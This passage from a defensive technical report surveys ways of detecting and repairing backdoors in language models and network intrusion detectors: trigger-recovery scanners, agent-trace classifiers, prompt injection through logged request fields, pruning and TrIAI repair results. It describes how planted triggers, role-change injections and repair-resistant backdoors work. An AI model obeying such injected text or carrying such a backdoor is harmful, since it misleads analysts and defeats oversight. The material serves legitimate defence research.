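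### Recovering a trigger from the model

Reese and colleagues conclude from the TrojAI programme that large language models make its traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". These models have so many weights that the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant, and there are too many possible trigger texts to search. A five-token trigger drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens could be any of about 3 × 10²² combinations (32,000⁵).

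Bullwinkel and colleagues, all at Microsoft, avoid most of this search because backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that poisoned them. Their scanner works through these steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects what the model writes under 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned examples, complete with the trigger.
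2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur.
3. It places each string before ordinary prompts and checks whether the replies change, whether they become more predictable, and whether the model processes the string separately from the prompt.

For the last sign, the scanner uses attention, the weight *a*ᵢⱼ that the model gives to token *j* when it processes token *i*. If the candidate string takes up the first *X* of *N* tokens, the average attention from the prompt to the string is

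*A* = [ 1 / ((*N* − *X*) · *X*) ] · Σᵢ₌ₓ₊₁…ₙ Σⱼ₌₁…ₓ *a*ᵢⱼ

A low *A* is suspicious. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token did so about half the time.

According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed reply to the trigger and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Six others wrote insecure code, which varied from reply to reply, and the scanner recovered a working trigger for most of them. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights.

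Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false flags. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. If 2% of models were tampered with, as in the earlier example, a model flagged by that scanner would have only an 8% chance of being one of them.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that a supplier offers only as an online service. The scanner may also miss other kinds of backdoor, and the company recommends it as one of several defences.

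Topic triggers are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of a backdoor triggered by obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the trigger. The samples were short and taken at a single setting, so they test the idea behind Microsoft's scanner more than the scanner itself.

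*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that searches a language model's weights for backdoor triggers without running the model. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, but failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to the method.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that combines weight comparisons with tests of the model's output. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", and the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". The scanner therefore had no false positives at the "backdoored" level, but it cleared no models. Tanveer developed the scanner on these same models, so its error rates on new ones may be higher.

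### Judging an agent by its behaviour

A buyer without access to a model's weights can still record what an agent does. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, collected 1,198 traces from agents built on six commercial and open models, half of them with simulated backdoors. He calculated 51 features for each trace, such as the time between steps, the order of the tools and the amount of data they returned, and trained a classifier to distinguish traces with backdoors from those without.

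A classifier trained on one model's traces was right 92.7% of the time on that model, but only 49.2% on the others, which is no better than guessing. Timing varied widely between models, and Sanna notes that this may be partly due to the computers that ran them. Training on all six models and telling the classifier which model had produced each trace raised accuracy to 90.6%. Leaving out the model's identity lowered it only to 89.8%, so most of the improvement came from the broader training data.

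These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Sanna put malicious examples into the prompt or altered the agent's tools instead of retraining a model to contain a backdoor, and he kept only backdoor traces in which at least two features differed clearly from normal behaviour. He also assumed the attacker would not try to avoid detection. Even so, he estimates that with 10,000 sessions a day, 100 of them malicious, the classifier would miss 7 malicious sessions and wrongly flag about 703 harmless ones, so only 12% of its flags would be correct.

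A defender who has the model's weights can also monitor its activations, the internal values it computes as it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers trained on these values separated harmful from normal behaviour almost perfectly, even when their training examples did not include the trigger. The experimenters had built the backdoored models themselves, so it is uncertain how well this works on a backdoor of unknown design.

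### Hostile text in the logs

Like evasion, prompt injection can mislead a language model that has not been poisoned. For example, an attacker can send a web request with a message to the model in one of the fields that the server logs. When the model reads the log, it may treat the message as an instruction.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* tested this on security logs, which makes it the closest of these studies to real alert sorting. Messages that told the model to ignore its instructions were ineffective. When the model classified events, the strongest attack was text that tried to give it a different role. Summaries were much easier to manipulate than classifications or proposed responses. Analysts who read only the summary of a case are therefore easier to mislead than those who also read the records behind it.

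The two problems need different checks. The table is based on how each attack works, because none of these studies compared the checks on alerts.

| Check | Poisoned model | Hostile text in a log |
|---|---|---|
| History of the model and its training data | Can expose altered files or planted examples | No help, because the model is sound |
| Scan of the model's files | Finds some fixed phrases | No help |
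| Filter for instructions in log fields | Misses triggers that look like ordinary text | Catches some messages |
| Same case given to a separately trained model | The answers should differ | Both models may follow the text |
| Limits on the agent's tools | Reduce the damage | Reduce the damage |

An investigator who finds suspicious text in a log can run it several times through the deployed model and through a comparable one with a trusted history. Even an unpoisoned model may follow an instruction hidden in the text, though less often than a poisoned one. In the training-environment experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, the hidden instruction worked on 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks before the agent learned from poisoned traces, and on 100% and 92% afterwards. A single test on the web agent would therefore prove little, but in ten tests the unpoisoned agent would follow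 the instruction about four times and the poisoned one about nine.

Hostile text can also create a backdoor if an organization trains its next agent on the current one's investigations. If the current agent followed an instruction in a log, the next one would be trained to do the same. The organization should keep such cases, and any others that contain the same text, out of the training data until an analyst has reviewed them.

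## Watching the system in use and responding to suspected tampering

A detector that has passed every inspection may still contain a backdoor, and any later retraining can add one. Reese and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring a model continuously while it is in use, as well as checking its origin and filtering its inputs. The experiments below used public network captures, malware collections and pictures, not fielded military systems. Worked examples without a named source use invented figures.

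### Replaying known traffic

The simplest ongoing check is to replay a fixed set of recorded attacks and harmless traffic every week and after each retraining. An unchanged detector should give exactly the same answers each time, so even one different answer means that the model, the software around it or the alarm threshold has changed.

Retraining changes some of a model's answers even without tampering, so the operator has to look at the direction of the changes. Suppose the new version misses 15 recorded attacks that the old one caught, and catches 3 that the old one missed. If retraining without tampering were equally likely to lose or gain a detection, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

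This check can expose a swapped model file, a broken sensor or the slow poisoning of a detector that learns from live data. It works best when the operator replays packets through the whole system, because feeding the detector ready-made traffic summaries skips the sensor and the software that produces them. But it won't reveal a backdoor unless a recording contains the trigger. An attacker who knows the recordings can also make sure the poisoned detector still handles them correctly, so the operator should keep some of them secret and never use any of the recordings for training.

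### Comparing the detector with another one

A tester can look for unknown triggers by altering the recorded attacks and seeing which changes make them pass as harmless. Spelter and colleagues change one feature at a time, by adding an amount to it, overwriting it, or replacing it with a value from harmless traffic. They then note the smallest change that lets a chosen share of attacks through, such as 80%.

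Sound detectors also react strongly to some features. In a test where the group had poisoned the rate of backward packets (those sent in reply), that feature came only 21st when they ranked features by the size of the change needed. They therefore trained a second model of the same design on a small set of trusted reference data, ran the search on both models, and scored each feature by how much the results differed:

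score = [ Δ + *A* + √(Δ² + *A*²) ] / 3

Here Δ is the difference in the size of the change needed, and *A* is the difference in the highest attack success rate. The group divides each by the largest difference found for any feature. The rate of backward packets ranked first by this score, as did flow duration in a model where the group had poisoned that feature. In a third model, the poisoned feature ranked second, behind an unpoisoned one.

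Because of the division, some feature always has *A* = 1, so the top score is at least 0.67 even if both models are sound, a problem the paper does not discuss. The ranking can help an analyst who already suspects a backdoor to find the feature responsible, but a high score is not evidence of a backdoor. The search can also miss a trigger that works only as a combination of features. The method takes too much computing for continuous use, but the group considers it suitable for checks during periodic retraining.

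The operator can run a second detector beside the first on live traffic and record where they disagree. An intruder who uses the trigger should set off the second detector but not the first. However, on a network with 10 million flows a day, two detectors that each raise false alarms on 0.1% of flows could disagree about nearly 20,000, ten times as many as the analysts in the earlier example could read. Grouping the disagreements by shared values helps, because twenty with the same unusual time-to-live deserve more attention than thousands with nothing in common.

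The second detector has to be built without the first one's training data, because two models trained on the same poisoned dataset will probably both miss the attack. Hand-written rules meet this requirement, but they detect only the attacks their writers knew about.

### Watching alert rates by feature

The operator can also count the flows with each value of each field and calculate what share of them raise an alert. A campaign of forged alarms should appear as a sudden rise for one or a few values.

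A hidden intrusion is much harder to see this way. If 0.1% of flows normally raise an alert, 40 flows without one are unremarkable. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation only after about 3,000 flows without an alert (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%), and an intruder may need only a few dozen. For fields with few possible values, a list of values that have never occurred before is more useful. The Norwegian trigger, a time-to-live of 66, would have been on this list from its first flow. The list does not help with timing triggers, because almost every duration is new.

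Both counts produce false warnings. An operator who tests 121 fields every day, with a threshold that normal traffic crosses by chance once in 1,000 tests, will get a false warning about every eight days. New software and new machines cause more of them. The operator should also compare each week's traffic with traffic from a fixed earlier period, since an attacker who changes the traffic slowly enough will never cause a large difference between one week and the next.

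### Marking exercise data

Replaying attacks risks repeating the 1979 alarm, when test data reached a live warning display. Each exercise record should carry a mark, and software should check for it wherever a record could become an alert, a message to another command or a training example. The detector should not receive the mark as an input, or it may learn to treat marked attacks differently, which would make the exercise useless.

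An attacker could also copy an unprotected exercise mark onto a real attack so that everybody ignored it. The exercise staff should therefore sign each record with a secret key and give the duty officer a schedule, so that a marked attack outside the scheduled hours counts as real. The mark is most likely to fail by accident, when a program converts the records to another format, drops the field it does not recognize, and passes them on as live traffic.

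### Confirmation by independent sensors

Officers who watch for missiles compare data from satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, with data from radars, which detect the missile in flight. The US military calls this dual phenomenology. A network defender can similarly compare an alert from flow records with the logs of the machine under attack.

Suppose two detectors each give a false alarm in one period out of 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in the same period once in a million. Now suppose that they share a part, such as the program that prepares their inputs, and that somebody has compromised it so that it sets off both detectors in one period out of 10,000. With *p* for the false-alarm rate of each detector and *q* for the failure rate of the shared part, the chance of a joint false alarm is

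*P* = *q* + (1 − *q*) · *p*² = 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000101

This is about 100 times the figure for independent detectors. If a period is an hour, joint false alarms come about every 14 months instead of every 114 years. Better detectors would hardly help, because nearly all of the joint rate comes from the shared part. If each detector gave a false alarm only once in 10,000 periods, the joint rate would fall by about 1%.

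A compromised part that both detectors share also makes a joint alarm less likely to be real. Suppose a real attack occurs once in 100,000 periods and each detector independently catches 95% of attacks. About 90% of joint alarms are real if the detectors are fully independent, compared with about 8% if they share the compromised part. An evaluator should therefore trace both detectors back to everything they share, including the point where they tap the network, the clock and the training data. Even sensors that share nothing can report the same decoy if an attacker builds it well enough.

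Requiring both detectors to agree before responding catches only 90% of attacks (0.95 × 0.95), and an attacker who triggers a backdoor in either one can prevent a response. Responding when either detector raises an alert catches 99.75% of attacks but produces nearly twice as many false alarms as one detector alone. One alert is enough reason for an analyst to look, but cutting off a network or warning a head of state should require confirmation.

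### The first hours after a suspicion

An operator who suspects tampering should first preserve the evidence by stopping automatic retraining, which could overwrite the model, and copying the weights, settings, code, training data and access logs. The operator should also store a hash of each copy somewhere else. Recorded packets are the most urgent to copy, because many networks delete them after a few days for lack of space, and the summaries that remain may not contain the trigger.

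The defender then falls back on other detection, such as rules, an independent detector or more work by analysts. The suspect detector can usually keep running alongside these. If it has a backdoor that hides intrusions, its "harmless" labels are unreliable but its alerts are still useful. The reverse is true of a backdoor that forges alarms. In either case, the defender should stop any automatic response to the detector's alerts. An attacker may even raise the suspicion on purpose, because getting a sound detector shut down is an easy way to blind the defender.

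Restoring an earlier version of the model takes minutes, but it helps only if that version predates the compromise. If an attacker poisoned a public dataset before the first training run, every version has the backdoor. If the attacker poisoned live data gradually, there may be no clear line between clean and compromised versions. An investigator who knows the trigger can test it on each stored version. Otherwise, the investigator has to choose a version using the dates when data, labels and code changed, and should pick one from before the first suspicious change.

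The operator then has to find out what the detector missed. At 10 million flows a day, ninety days of traffic contains 900 million flows. A second detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 900,000. If the investigators know the trigger and 0.001% of flows carry it, they have only 9,000 to examine. If the tampering caused forged alarms instead, they should review the decisions that followed, such as blocking addresses or writing rules to silence a type of alert.

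### Sabotage or an ordinary fault

Defenders can take all of these steps before they have proof of sabotage. Whether it was sabotage affects what they do next, because a saboteur may still have access and may have planted more than one trigger. An accidental shortcut can look exactly like a backdoor when investigators examine the model's internals, so how the flaw arose and who has used it are more useful clues.

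| Clue | Suggests a fault | Suggests sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| When the mistakes began | After an update or a change in the network | After a change to data or code that nobody can explain |
| Where the responsible value comes from | Known programs or machines produce it | Nothing in normal use produces it |
| Which traffic carries it | Mostly harmless traffic | Mostly attacks, often from unrelated machines |
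| Training records with the value | Correct labels, but too few attacks | Copies of real attacks labelled harmless |

A value in attack traffic that serves no purpose except to exploit the model's weakness is strong evidence that the sender knew about the weakness. It doesn't prove that the sender planted the weakness, because an intruder can also find an accidental one by trial and error. Trial and error tends to leave failed attempts in the logs, so an intruder who used the right value on the first attempt probably learned it some other way.

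### Pruning the Thales detector

Pruning means setting some of a network's weights to zero so that the units responsible for a backdoor stop working. Spelter and colleagues ran inputs with and without the trigger through their poisoned detector and looked for units that responded differently to the two. They switched these off one by one, starting with those that contributed most to the backdoor, until the attack success rate fell below a limit. They then trained the network briefly on clean data it had not seen before. They report results only for brute-force password guessing.

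| Share of training data poisoned | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.28 | 0.03 | 89% |
| 0.002% | 0.79 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.005% | 1.00 | 0.26 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 0.05% | 1.00 | 0.01 | 99% |

The repair nearly eliminated the backdoor in four of the five cases. The exception was 0.005%, the smallest share at which the original backdoor worked every time. The paper gives no reason for the exception and reports no repeated runs, so it could be a property of backdoors at that threshold or chance in a single run. An attack success rate of 0.26 would rarely hide a long series of password guesses, but it is a serious risk if the same weakness affects attacks that need only one connection. Operators should measure the attack success rate after every repair, because one who relied on the other four results would have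 returned a faulty detector to service.

A software mistake can also undo the pruning, because the pruned weights have to stay at zero throughout later training. In the first version of the code behind *TARE* (2026), a study of the drawbacks of such repairs, later training made the zeroed weights nonzero again, so the "pruned" network was an ordinary retrained one.

### Removing paths from the Norwegian detector

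Høyheim and colleagues repaired their detector without further training. After their search identified the trigger field, they listed the paths through the network that more than 50 records in the suspicious cluster had used. They then deleted the weights connecting the trigger field to the first layer of units along those paths. They changed no other layer, which limits the damage to the detector's normal performance, although ordinary traffic may also use some of the deleted weights.

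| Trigger | Flows tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One field | Attacks with the trigger | 5.19% | 90.91% |
| One field | Attacks without it | 91.34% | 90.91% |
| One field | Harmless flows with the trigger | 99.98% | 98.90% |
| Two fields | Attacks with the trigger | 0.00% | 90.48% |
| Two fields | Attacks without it | 90.91% | 90.91% |
| Two fields | Harmless flows with the trigger | 99.99% | 99.96% |

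After the repair, the trigger made almost no difference to whether the detector caught an attack. The detector still missed about 9% of attacks, as it had before the repair when the trigger was absent. The repair had a side effect with one trigger field, where false alarms on harmless flows that carried the trigger rose from 0.02% to 1.1%.

These figures probably come from a test with few attacks. All the published percentages are consistent with a test set of 10,000 flows, of which 231 were attacks. If so, 90.91% and 90.48% differ by a single flow, and the true detection rate could easily be four points higher or lower. The repair also works only if the trigger uses distinct paths through the neural network.

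### Repairs that worked on some backdoors and not others

Other studies are less encouraging. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) compares repair methods on networks that classify small colour pictures. The table gives the attack success rate after repair with four of these methods, all of which remove suspicious units. Before the repair, every backdoor worked at least 98% of the time.

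| Backdoor | Fine-pruning | CLP | ANP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 33% | 3% | 7% |
| Trojan | 2% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Blend | 14% | 30% | 91% | 89% |
| WaNet | 1% | 100% | 1% | 88% |
| IAB | 0% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| Lira | 0% | 4% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-pruning, which the Thales group adapted, did best overall but had no effect on BadNets, the oldest and simplest backdoor in the table. CLP failed on WaNet and also reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures to 10%. An operator who doesn't know which kind of backdoor is present can't tell from the table which defence to use.

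Attackers can also design backdoors that survive repair. *IU* (2026) describes a backdoor with a nearly invisible trigger in networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Further training and fine-pruning, each using 1% of the original data as clean samples, lowered its success rate by less than eight percentage points. The evidence closest to attack detection is in *RAMP* (2026), which tested clean-label backdoors in malware detectors. After fine-pruning, the trigger still worked 88.6% of the time on one detector and 14.9% on another. *RAMP* suggests the backdoor survived because it wasn't confined to a few otherwise idle units. A different defence, which tries to isolate poisoned files during training, reduced clean accuracy from 98.86% to 55.95% and left the attack success rate at 99.85%.

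*TARE* states that whether a repair removes a backdoor depends on the particular combination of model and attack, including how intensively the model trained on the poisoned data. Knowing which repair method was used is little help in predicting the result. Pruning and further training can lower the accuracy of any model, poisoned or not, so the tester should apply the same repair to an otherwise identical model that never saw poisoned data, to avoid blaming the whole loss on removing the backdoor. In one of the paper's comparisons, the repair lowered the clean model's accuracy by 2.34 points, and removing the backdoor caused almost no further loss.

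### The TrojAI results

The TrojAI programme scored repairs with a measure called fidelity, which multiplies the share of the attack success rate that the repair removed by the share of accuracy that the model kept:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

A perfect repair scores 1. Assuming accuracy did not change, the Thales repairs score 0.74 at 0.005% and 0.99 at 0.01%. The Norwegian repairs score about 0.90, mostly because the detector already missed some attacks without a trigger. Fidelity therefore understates how well a repair worked when the detector was imperfect to begin with.

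Reese and colleagues report results for street-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors. Simple weight pruning scored 0.52 and reduced the accuracy of the clean models to 51%, so repairing a model merely as a precaution can ruin a sound one. A second approach leaves the weights unchanged and adds a network that compares the activations for each new picture with those for 300 reference pictures. When the network rejected pictures that looked suspicious, the approach scored 0.79. When it corrected the activations instead, the score was 0.97 in the results table but 0.94 in the text.

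Few operators could copy this success, because the additional network learned from 288 classifiers that the evaluators had already labeled clean or backdoored. An operator with one network detector has no comparable set. The method also depends on clean reference pictures. When 5 of the 300 were poisoned, the attack success rate after correction rose from about 18% to 26%.

Some methods do not require the defender to know the trigger. In selective amnesia, the defender trains the model on clean data with random labels until this erases both its normal task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the normal task with a small set of correct labels. Reese and colleagues consider this method promising. For large language models, the best of seven entries reached a fidelity of only 0.52.

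The programme concluded that removing a backdoor without harming normal performance remains an unsolved scientific problem. Its methods can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain that the model is clean afterwards.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Repairs that start from a trigger fail if nobody can find it, and the 2022 proof described earlier shows that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that it may still be possible to remove such backdoors. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

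The idea comes from older work on programs that make occasional mistakes. Suppose a program *P* adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 (it keeps only the last two digits) and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y* safely, the user picks a random number *u* and calculates

*P*( *P*(*x* + *u*) + *P*(*y* − *u*) )

For *x* = 27, *y* = 15 and *u* = 60, the inner results are 87 and 55, which add up to 142, or 42 modulo 100. The user never asks for 27 + 15 directly, so it doesn't matter if the program gets that sum wrong. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time. After 101 repetitions with new random numbers, the most common answer is wrong in at most about 1% of cases.

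A backdoored detector is also a program that is right on most inputs and wrong on a few, except that an attacker has chosen the few. For quantities that depend on the features in a roughly linear way, Goldwasser and colleagues pick two random points on a straight line with the input *x*\*, each of which looks like an ordinary input when taken alone. With the right multiplier *λ*,

*x*\* = *x* + *λ*(*x*′ − *x*), so the estimate is *f*(*x*) + *λ*[ *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*) ]

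where *f* is the suspect model. The defender repeats this and takes the median. The attacker can control *f* at *x*\*, but could spoil many of the random points only by making the model noticeably inaccurate, which an ordinary test would reveal.

Reese and colleagues mention randomized smoothing as a defence with guarantees. It averages the model's answers over inputs near the one being classified. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a backdoor can defeat it, because the attacker can corrupt the model's answers all around a chosen input without much effect on overall accuracy.

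A second method produces an entire clean model. It works when the features are yes-or-no and the true labels depend on a limited number of strong patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender queries the suspect model to learn which combinations of features matter. Any sufficiently accurate model yields the same list, with or without a backdoor. The defender then estimates the weight of each combination from trusted samples, so the attacker has no influence on the result.

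The guarantee is that the output would be essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker had supplied. It does not ensure that a particular label is correct, since a model that has not been tampered with makes mistakes too. Both constructions also require the true labels to have a simple structure and the inputs to be evenly spread, which network traffic is not. In the basic linear version, the suspect model's error on most inputs must be about 20*n* times smaller than the error the defender will accept in the output, where *n* is the number of features. For the Norwegian detector, which has 121 inputs, that is a factor of 2,420.

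No such method can work efficiently for every kind of data. If the labels follow no pattern, the suspect model's answers about some inputs reveal nothing about others, and the defender might as well train a new model. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day help with real models, but an operator cannot yet apply it to a working attack detector.

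### Repairing or retraining

| Option | What it requires | Time for a small detector | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete paths | The trigger and records that contain it | Hours | Other triggers |
| Prune and train briefly | The trigger and some clean data | Hours | A weakened backdoor, other triggers |
| Clean the old data and retrain | All the data and a thorough search | Days | Planted records that the search missed |
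| Retrain from trusted data | Enough records with a known history | Days, or months if somebody has to collect and label them | Lower accuracy, or a flaw in the trusted data |

The times are rough estimates. Høyheim and colleagues argue for repair because relabelling takes a lot of manual work, deleting suspicious records loses useful data, and retraining complex models can require too much computation. The last point matters little for a detector as small as theirs, because getting trustworthy labels is harder than retraining it.

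Cleaning the old data is risky because a few hundred planted records can be enough to create a backdoor. If a defender deleted only the suspicious cluster and missed 12% of the trigger flows, as in the Norwegian experiment with two fields, about 2,300 would remain in the full dataset, and the new model could learn the backdoor again. Spelter and colleagues suggest using the trigger's features to find such records and delete or correct them when the original data is available, and pruning the model when it isn't.

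Retraining from trusted data is the only option that also removes triggers nobody has found, provided the operator has closed the attacker's way in. If the training code was altered, for example, retraining with it would plant the backdoor again. A small trusted dataset may also produce a weaker detector. Suppose a repaired detector catches 91% of ordinary attacks and 70% of those with the trigger, and a newly trained one catches 85% of both. On average, the repaired one catches more if fewer than about 29% of attacks carry the trigger. But a capable attacker would save the trigger for the attacks that matter most, so the average is a poor guide for a military network.

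It is usually best to repair a small network detector within hours, use it only alongside other detection, and replace it once a model trained on trusted data is ready. A very large model, or one whose supplier won't share the data, may have to stay in service much longer after it is repaired, and the operator should limit what it can do without confirmation.

### Testing before the return to service

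Whoever repaired or retrained the detector should not be the only one to test it. The tester replays the known traffic again, then runs the same attacks with and without the trigger and compares the results. If the repair has worked, the detector should miss about the same share of both. If it catches every test attack without the trigger, it must also catch about 300 attacks with the trigger, missing none, before the tester can be 95% confident that the trigger works less than 1% of the time.

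The tester should also try values close to the trigger, parts of it, and harmless flows that contain it. The Norwegian repair caused extra false alarms on those harmless flows. If the detector passes, it can run beside the fallback for a few weeks before anybody relies on its "harmless" labels again. The operator should also keep a simple rule that raises an alert whenever the old trigger appears. This takes almost no effort, and an alert may reveal an intruder who doesn't know that the backdoor is gone.
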